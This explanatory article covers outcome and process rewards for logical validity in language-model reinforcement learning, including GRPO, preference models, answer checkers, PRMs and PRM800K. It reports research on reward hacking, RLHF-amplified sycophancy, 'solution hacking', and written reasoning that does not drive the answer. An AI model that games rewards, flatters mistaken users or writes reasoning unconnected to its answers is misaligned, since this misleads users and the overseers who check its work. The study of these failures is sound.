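# Process and outcome reward models for logical validity in language model training

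## What a logic reward measures and how it differs from a preference reward

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. Later, in post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

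A *preference reward model* is a separate model trained on comparisons between responses to predict which one people would prefer. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or result, such as whether a sum is correct. A *process reward* depends on the individual steps of written reasoning. A *logic reward* is an outcome or process reward designed to favour valid reasoning, while a *general reward* is designed to favour broad qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, safety or style. Most of the direct evidence on logic rewards comes from small open models and from mathematics problems and logic puzzles, so it may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

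### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random, so the same prompt can yield different responses. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of complete responses, or *rollouts*, and the reward function scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts that scored above the group average more likely and the rest less likely.

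Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the core of this update as a product of two quantities: the direction in which to move the weights to make an output more likely, and a number for how good the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely and a negative number makes it less likely, while zero leaves the weights alone. In most current methods that number is the *advantage*, which states how much better a rollout scored than a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, takes the baseline from the group itself. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

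Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs another large model to estimate the baseline; GRPO does without it and so saves memory. When the reward is a single number for the whole response, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A good line and a blunder in the same rollout get the same push.

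Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to a rare success on a hard problem, but also to a rare failure on an easy one. The Dr. GRPO variant drops the division for this reason. The policy learns only from differences in reward, so if all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

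Most recipes also penalise drift from the starting model. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from that copy's. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. GRPO separately limits each update by comparing a rollout's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and clipping the ratio to a narrow band around 1. The KL penalty is common, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the objectives of two successors to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, without it.

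### What a preference reward model learns

The same loop runs on any source of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the source is a record of choices. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and a reward model learns a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x such that differences in score predict the picks. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

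P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A preference score therefore has no threshold above which a response counts as right.

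The formula does not refer to truth or logic either. A label records which response won but, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) puts it, not why, so any feature that reliably wins comparisons can raise the score. Researchers have paid particular attention to two such features, length and agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators across several data-collection efforts tended to pick the longer response, and that they reward sycophancy, the habit of affirming what the user believes even when it is false. Written principles do not necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted a reward to the preferences of Google's Gemma model when guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Sycophancy had a positive weight in the fitted reward, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

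Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured these tendencies in five open reward models, four of them near the top of a standard leaderboard. The length test used grade-school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer first with a concise correct one, then with a padded correct one of about 480 words. The oldest reward model did no better than chance with the concise answer but picked the padded one at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised the padded answer even though it was correct. The direction of the length bias therefore depends on the model and its data. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

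Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models agree with mistaken users by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model had ranked correctly without one. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A correction that worked for length and hedging did not work here, because weakening agreement with mistaken users also weakened agreement with users who were right. The experiment measured the reward models but did not train policies on them.

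Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a tilt. If the optimiser solves the penalised objective exactly, the trained policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by e^(r/β). Take any yes-or-no behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and let p be its rate in the reference model. Training changes that rate by

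p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of the responses that show the behaviour, m₀ the average weight of those that do not, and Z the average over all responses. Sycophancy grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the reference model almost never endorses the falsehood, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify. But the weights are exponential, so a few sycophantic responses with extremely high scores can push the rate up even where corrections score better on average.

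Shapira and colleagues contrast a preference reward with a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes, for example by running unit tests on code. If a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, the checker is badly specified, but a preference reward may favour them because the model has learned its data well.

### Five meanings of "correct"

Logic rewards are meant to measure correctness, which can refer to several different properties. A small puzzle can distinguish them. A user gives three premises: if it rained, the street is wet; if the street is wet, the match is cancelled; and the match was not cancelled. The user asks whether it rained and mentions being fairly sure that it did.

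The reasoning in Response A is that the match was not cancelled, so the street was not wet, so it did not rain. In Response B, it is that cancellation implies rain and the match was not cancelled, so it did not rain. Response C is a warm agreement with the user that it very probably rained, because rain wets the streets and organisers often go ahead in bad weather.

An inference is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Both of A's inferences are valid. B reaches the right answer through two mistakes. B first reverses the premise that rain leads to cancellation, treating cancellation as proof of rain, although a burst pipe could also wet the street and stop the match. B then draws a conclusion about rain from the absence of a cancellation, which would be invalid even if cancellation did imply rain.

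Invalid inferences of this kind often read well. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating models that have had no post-training, gives a similar example: if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner; Sam made dinner; therefore Ann had lunch. It argues that a model trained only to produce plausible text uses the same internal circuits to reach this conclusion as it does to reach valid ones. Plausibility and validity are different properties, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tests models on each in a separate task.

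The verdict on a step also depends on which statements the checker tests it against. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a step passes if the puzzle's premises and background constraints entail it. Applied literally, that test accepts every line of response B. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if the match was cancelled, it rained" follows from the premise that the match was not cancelled. "It did not rain" also follows from the premises, by the reasoning in response A. B's only error is the inference between these lines, which the test does not check. *LogicTrack* (2026) instead tests whether the statements that a step uses entail the step's conclusion. B's last inference fails that test and would earn at most the partial credit that the method gives to undecided steps.

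An argument is **sound** if it is valid and its premises are true. If wet streets do not lead to cancelled matches, response A is still valid but no longer sound. In a puzzle, the premises are true by stipulation, so what matters in practice is whether the response sticks to them. *LogicTrack* scores this separately from validity. Each step receives λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification, where fidelity concerns whether the step's assertions come from the given premises or acceptable common sense, and verification concerns whether the conclusion follows. Many papers use "sound" loosely for a step that merely follows, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, which merges truth and validity into one label.

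Whether an argument has **a true conclusion** depends on the facts, in this case whether it rained. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound or invalid one can have one too, as B does.

**A matching final answer.** An answer checker compares a response's final answer with a stored solution. A match is evidence that the answer is true, but it is only as reliable as the answer key and the comparison, and on a yes-or-no question a random guess matches half the time. A response with the right final answer and at least one invalid step, such as B, is a *flawed positive*. An answer-based reward gives it the same credit as a fully correct response, a problem that *FAPO* (2025) aims to fix. The paper found flawed positives throughout training. Early on, they sped up learning by providing shortcuts to right answers that the policy could not yet reach properly. Later, they could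 hold learning back by reinforcing unreliable habits.

The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning can be large. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained a model on logic problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Answer accuracy rose strongly, but the model's score for sound reasoning, as judged by a GPT model, rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone solved more competition problems as it was given more attempts. When the reasoning also had to be right, it solved far fewer, and the number seemed to level off at around 64 attempts.

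Even a flawless derivation may have played no part in producing the answer, because a model can settle on "no" at once and write response A afterwards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by cutting the written reasoning short after each token and making the model answer immediately. They compare the probability of its answer at each cut with the probability after the full reasoning, and average the differences. An average near zero means that the model had its answer before the reasoning started. They also measure whether a different model can recover the answer from the reasoning without reading the question.

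Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answer rewards on 40 tasks. The model's reliance on its written reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the companion measure fell on 17. Where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well or better. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Most likely, the model could do many of these tasks without writing anything down, so the result may not hold for problems that need long derivations. It does show that a right answer and readable steps do not prove that the model relied on its reasoning. Adding the two measures to the reward raised both without lowering accuracy.

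### How the three rewards rank the same responses

The scores below are illustrative and treat A, B and C as one group of rollouts. The preference scores represent a reward model that favors agreement. The process reward scores inferences rather than isolated lines, and it gives each response the score of its worst step, following the principle in Jia and colleagues that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. The advantage from the GRPO formula is in brackets.

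| Response | Preference reward | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid steps, right answer | 1.0 (0.00) | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+1.41) |
| B: fallacy, right answer | 0.4 (−1.22) | 1 (+0.71) | 0 (−0.71) |
| C: agreeable, wrong answer | 1.6 (+1.22) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.71) |

The preference reward makes C more likely and B less likely, but pushes A, the only valid response, neither up nor down. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C's lead of 0.6 points over A means that C would be chosen over A 65% of the time. Optimisation can greatly enlarge this modest preference. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of C against A by e⁶, or about 400. An annotator who works through the puzzle would prefer A, and a reward model trained on many such annotators' choices could rank A first. Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, the best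 on this point still sided with the mistaken user about a quarter of the time.

The outcome reward gives A and B the same score and C a lower one. If the group had contained only A and B, both advantages would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the difference between them. Only the process reward scores A above both B and C. With worst-step scoring, however, it gives B and C the same score, so it doesn't distinguish a bad argument for the right answer from a bad argument for the wrong one. Many training runs therefore combine answer and step scores.

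This process reward is an ideal one. A *process reward model* (PRM), which learns to score steps from examples, may track something other than validity. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that mark whether a step is correct from labels that estimate how likely it is to lead to the right answer, and B's steps could do well on the second kind. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared an outcome reward and two PRMs against independent annotations of step validity, and concluded that existing rewards mostly follow the outcome. Rewards that use a *formal checker*, a program that decides whether a formally written step follows, also have gaps. *VeriLogic* (2026) scores the final answer separately from the reasoning paths and uses a program to check the proofs that the policy submits, but these checks do not cover every sentence of ordinary language in between.

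According to Jia and colleagues, step labels from people are prohibitively expensive to collect, whereas checking a final answer is cheap. Checking requires a known answer, however, and Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that such answers can be hard to obtain and compare, which confines rule-based checkers largely to easily checked mathematics and code. Preference reward models apply to almost any prompt, but the usual kind scores a response without first writing out any reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues say this makes it prone to *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

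| | Preference reward | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Choices between pairs of responses, by people or by another model | A program that compares answers or runs tests, or a learned outcome reward model (ORM) | Step labels from people or automated estimates, usually by way of a PRM, or a formal checker |
| What is scored | The whole response, relative to others for the same prompt | The final answer or result | Each written step, given the problem and the earlier steps |
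| What the score cannot register | Errors that annotators overlook, and their reasons for choosing | How the response reached its answer | Whether the policy relied on the steps, and whether stipulated premises are true |
| Cost | Annotators' time for many comparisons; scoring is then cheap and works on almost any prompt | Low per response, but the task needs a known answer or a test | High for human step labels; formal checkers need the steps in formal language |

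## Rewarding the conclusion: answer checkers and outcome reward models

An outcome reward can come from a learned model or a program. The learned model, called an *outcome reward model* (ORM), reads a solution and estimates the probability that its answer is right. The program is usually an answer checker, and training on rewards that a program computes is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Learned models came first, but programs are now the standard source of rewards for training language models to reason.

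### From learned verifiers to answer matching

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early ORM built at OpenAI, which the team called a verifier. They also released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that many later studies use. They trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels. For each new problem, the verifier ranked 100 candidate solutions and the system returned the top one. This selection helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They did not use the verifier to train the first model.

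Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so the verifier learned from some bad examples labelled as good. They also found that accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more candidates, up to about 400, and then fell. They attributed the drop to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that happens to score very well. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a reward model than choosing among candidates does, because the policy changes to raise the score.

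According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards wherever it could because rules resist manipulation. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a program could find it, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. DeepSeek kept a learned reward model for free-form answers. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used no learned reward models, whether for outcomes or for steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

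An ORM does at least read the whole solution, however, which an answer checker does not.

### How often a bad argument earns the reward

An answer checker rewards the fallacies of response B in the rain puzzle as much as the valid inferences of response A. The damage depends on how often flawed reasoning ends in the right answer. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward for such a response spurious. Its probability is

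P(flawed reasoning) × P(right answer | flawed reasoning)

For a question with k options, they model the second factor as

(1 − λ)s + λ/k

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the policy's tendency to pick the right option for some other bad reason, such as the wrong options being obviously implausible. When λ is 1, the policy only guesses, and succeeds with probability 1/k.

The table below shows the share of rewarded rollouts that would be flawed positives from guessing alone. It assumes that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer and that every other rollout is a random guess.

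| Possible answers | Valid reasoning in 20% of rollouts | Valid reasoning in 5% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 29% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% |

Blind guessing therefore rarely works on problems with open-ended numerical answers, but fallacies like B's systematically lead to the right answer.

Guo and colleagues estimated how often models actually reach a right answer through flawed reasoning by having a model judge the reasoning of two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and then having people verify the judgments. This happened in 24.1% of responses when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. If flawed reasoning were equally common in both versions and led only to random guesses, the rate would have fallen fivefold, but it fell by a factor of about 2.5. Replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones also lowered the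 rate, from 26.0% to 11.0% on medical questions.

They also trained both models on two-option questions, where a guess succeeds half the time. The Llama model later scored 49.4% on a ten-option test when the wrong option in training was the one it had been least likely to pick, compared with 53.2% when it was the one it had been most likely to pick. The Qwen model scored 39.9% and 47.0%, respectively. Both models also wrote shorter responses when the wrong options were weak, which suggests that they were skipping the reasoning.

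The right-hand column of the table suggests a further problem with hard questions. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) cites the Llama 3 developers' observation that right answers often come with wrong explanations on questions where few sampled answers are right. Because GRPO gives extra weight to rare right answers, the answers it reinforces most strongly are also the most likely to have wrong explanations.

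Those pushes may not teach the policy much. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed mathematics problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems remained almost unsolved after training, even though the policy had earned some rewards on them. The rewarded rollouts often contained incoherent or wrong steps. Giving every problem the same number of correct rollouts in each update did not close the gap between these problems and the others. In the smallest model, the updates from these problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on the others did not carry over to them.

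### Faulty steps behind right answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. The DeepMind study used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K dataset. Human annotators read solutions with the right final answer and marked the first major mistake, if any. The *trace error* is the share of these solutions with a mistake, in effect a rate of flawed positives.

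One version of the model learned only from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because it covers every step. The table gives results for these two versions and for versions trained further against a reward model.

| Training | How the system chose its final solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
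|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, filtered by answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions, filtered by answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Own solutions, chosen by an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then training against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

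The first two rows are the most direct comparison. Final-answer accuracy was nearly the same, but the model that learned from answers alone made mistakes in far more of the solutions that reached the correct answer. The difference is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. If we count only mistakes that both annotators saw, the rates are 7.9% for the model trained on answers alone and 4.8% for the other. If we count mistakes that either annotator saw, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

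The abstract reports a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from PaLM, an earlier and much larger Google model given only worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from a system that imitated human solutions and then trained against an *outcome* reward model. The fall is therefore not a measure of the benefit of process supervision, though it is easy to misread as one.

The ORM did well on steps because it had learned to recognise correct ones, although its labels were based only on final answers. Its predictions after each step agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right result. An answer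 checker doesn't provide this accidental supervision of the steps, so the switch to programs lost it while making the reward harder to manipulate.

Trace error also covers more than invalid inference. In one example, the model correctly works out that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but one step says that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which is nonsense even though the arithmetic is right. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a later and much smaller comparison, looked more specifically for contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps. Of its four conditions, a reward weighted nine to one towards steps over answers gave the highest share of valid solutions, at 60%, but the test had only 45 questions.

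Evidence on stronger models comes from tests of finished systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of answer rewards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The audit was for *solution hacking*, in which a guess, a search or a remembered formula replaces the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of models flagged 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, compared with 2.2% on a separate set of easy textbook problems. Among solutions with the right answer, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

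To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions. The panel caught 61% of the hacks the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported. But with these error rates, the panel would overcount hacks whenever their true share was below about 30%, so the lowest figures may be too high.

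Some hacks are valid. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so these must be the right primes, but the audit counts the solution as a hack because the search bypassed the intended number theory. The audit's figures are therefore not rates of flawed positives, but they do indicate how much credit an answer checker gives to shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share of problems solved correctly without a hack fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

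### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

To test whether answers depend on the written reasoning, Yu and colleagues use the two measures described in the previous section. The first, which cuts the reasoning short, is *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR). Let pₖ be the probability of the model's eventual answer after k of the T tokens of reasoning. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

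The second score is *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the steps and produce an answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

Neither score measures validity. Response B could do well on both, since a reader who follows its faulty steps arrives at "no rain", and a policy can depend entirely on a fallacy. Low scores mean that someone who checked the steps would learn little about how the model got its answer.

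CIR fell on nearly half of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. It tended to stay low on tasks where it started low. On one task, a series of matrix operations, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. An answer checker gives such a response the same reward as a full derivation.

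On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly were about 5 points more accurate on average than models that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate.

The first of two remedies that worked was a short stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues tried on eight tasks with scores near zero. The model imitated reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, without seeing the final answers. Reinforcement learning alone left CIR near 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Adding the supervised stage with 64 examples raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65, and accuracy rose as well. Even two examples helped somewhat.

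The other remedy needs no expert examples. It adds one of the scores to the reward:

reward = answer reward + α × SR, or reward = answer reward + β × CIR

With α or β set to 1, training on either score generally raised the other too. A policy could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was near zero. *CRoS* (2026) develops a related reward that scrambles the written reasoning instead of cutting it short.

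On the hardest level of a standard mathematics benchmark, however, training on answers alone raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This suggests that the declines may not extend to problems that a model cannot solve without working them out.

### The case that answer rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that an answer checker improves reasoning without ever examining it. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning produces the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. (These are not the reward weights above.) In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

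correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues call this condition "logical coherence" and consider it plausible because models absorb a good deal of logic from their initial training.

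The earlier example with four options and 20% valid reasoning shows how this is compatible with rewarding fallacies. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, correct reasoning has an average advantage of +1.22 and flawed reasoning has an average of −0.31. Each flawed rollout that reaches the correct answer still receives +1.22. The average for flawed reasoning is negative only because three-quarters of those rollouts reach a wrong answer.

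The theorem therefore applies to flawed reasoning as a whole, not to each fallacy. Suppose an uncommon fallacy leads to the right answer 90% of the time in a group whose average accuracy is 40%. Its average advantage is about +1.02, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues use the same algebra to explain why responses grow longer during training, with long and short responses in place of correct and flawed ones. They also concede that a model's biases can lead to right answers by coincidence, and that training may then strengthen those biases.

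The formula also helps explain the results of Yu and colleagues. If a policy settles on its answer before it starts writing, the quality of the written reasoning has little effect on whether the answer is right. Then α and β are close, both average advantages are near zero, and the reward does little to keep the reasoning correct.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training that rewarded correct answers. Pass@K is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. On this measure, the untrained model caught up as K grew. They also introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a second model approves its reasoning. On two recent sets of competition problems, the trained model stayed ahead on this measure at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on easier problems and absent on a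 benchmark with many physics questions.

This evidence depends on how reliably the judge detects faulty reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. The judge from the original study accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the intact ones. Two larger judges also accepted both versions at nearly the same rates. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning made little difference either. Using the same judge throughout, the gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 points for older models like the one Wen and colleagues used, but 4.1 points for newer ones.

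A changed digit looks more like a slip than a fallacy. The judges did reject many solutions with correct answers from the older models, presumably for more obvious defects. The original result may therefore show that training on answers removes some badly broken reasoning, but it cannot show that the remaining reasoning is valid.

Such gains may reflect only a modest change in the model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 checkpoints of one very small model (1 billion parameters) as it trained on answers to mathematics problems. Its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. When they planted arithmetic errors in its solutions, a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activations about equally well at every checkpoint. The model became more likely to produce a good solution first, but it apparently did not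 get better at representing mistakes. Its accuracy gain was small, however, and larger gains might come with larger internal changes.

Wen and colleagues' training run also shows a limit on how far answer checking can improve reasoning. Among responses with right answers, the share whose reasoning the judge approved rose from the start and kept rising. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the responses. Once every rollout in a group has the right answer, an answer checker rewards them all equally and cannot correct the remaining flaws. Correcting them takes a signal that distinguishes between responses with the same answer, such as a penalty for right answers with flawed reasoning, or a model trained on step labels like those in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments.

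## Training a model to judge individual steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. Developers build one by splitting solutions into steps, labeling the steps, and training a language model to predict the labels. The labels determine what the model measures, and researchers disagree most about where to get them. Nearly all of this work concerns mathematics.

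### From a written solution to a row of scores

Splitting a solution into steps is mostly a matter of formatting. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team split solutions at blank lines. A step defined this way may contain one equation or several inferences, but it gets a single score.

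Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a typical architecture. They insert a special marker after every step and run the whole text through a language model once. At each marker, the model produces a vector of numbers representing the text so far, and a small two-layer network turns the vector into a probability that the step is correct. Because language models process text from left to right, the score depends on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, but not on later text. Lightman and colleagues used no extra network and instead trained the model to predict a single label token at the end of each step.

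Let rₜ be the PRM's probability that step t is correct, and let the label yₜ be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The standard objective is to minimise the cross-entropy

loss = −Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

Confident mistakes increase the loss the most. A score of 0.9 for a wrong step adds 2.30, while a score of 0.6 adds 0.92.

Labels become hard to define after a mistake. A step that correctly doubles a wrong number is a valid inference from a false premise, and annotators could reasonably mark it either way. Many PRMs therefore learn only where the first wrong step is. The probability that it is step j is

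P(first error at j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

and the probability that a solution of T steps has no error is r₁ × … × r_T. Training maximises the logarithm of the probability at the labelled position. Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60. It then puts a probability of 60% on a first error at step 3, 15% on no error, and 10% or less on each other position. Taking logarithms turns the product into the same sum as the cross-entropy, cut off at the first mistake. Later steps contribute nothing.

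A *generative PRM* writes a critique before its verdict. The one in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) receives the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step being judged and the later steps. It writes an analysis under four headings (consistency with earlier steps, use in later ones, validity of the step itself, relevance to the problem) and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". It was first trained to imitate a stronger model's analyses of solutions with planted errors, and then trained by reinforcement learning on hard examples. Writing an analysis of every step takes far more computation than producing a single score for it. Because this PRM needs the later steps, a search that chooses one step at a time must first generate the rest of the solution for each candidate step.

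Choosing between whole solutions requires a rule for combining step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. This penalizes long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and twenty have a product of 0.36. Taking the geometric mean instead gives 0.95 in both cases. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) applied both rules to the same scores from a Qwen PRM, with 32 candidate solutions for each of 500 competition problems. The rules picked different solutions to 216 of the problems. Comparing final answers would have missed nearly all of this disagreement, because the product led to 372 right answers and the mean to 369.

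### Human labels and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral (subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Because a PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, the team looked for solutions that ended in a wrong answer but scored well with the best PRM so far, and retrained that PRM as labels came in. In a simulated version of the process, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. Annotators stopped at the first mistake, which kept labeling costs down but meant that step labels added only the position of that mistake to the information in outcome labels.

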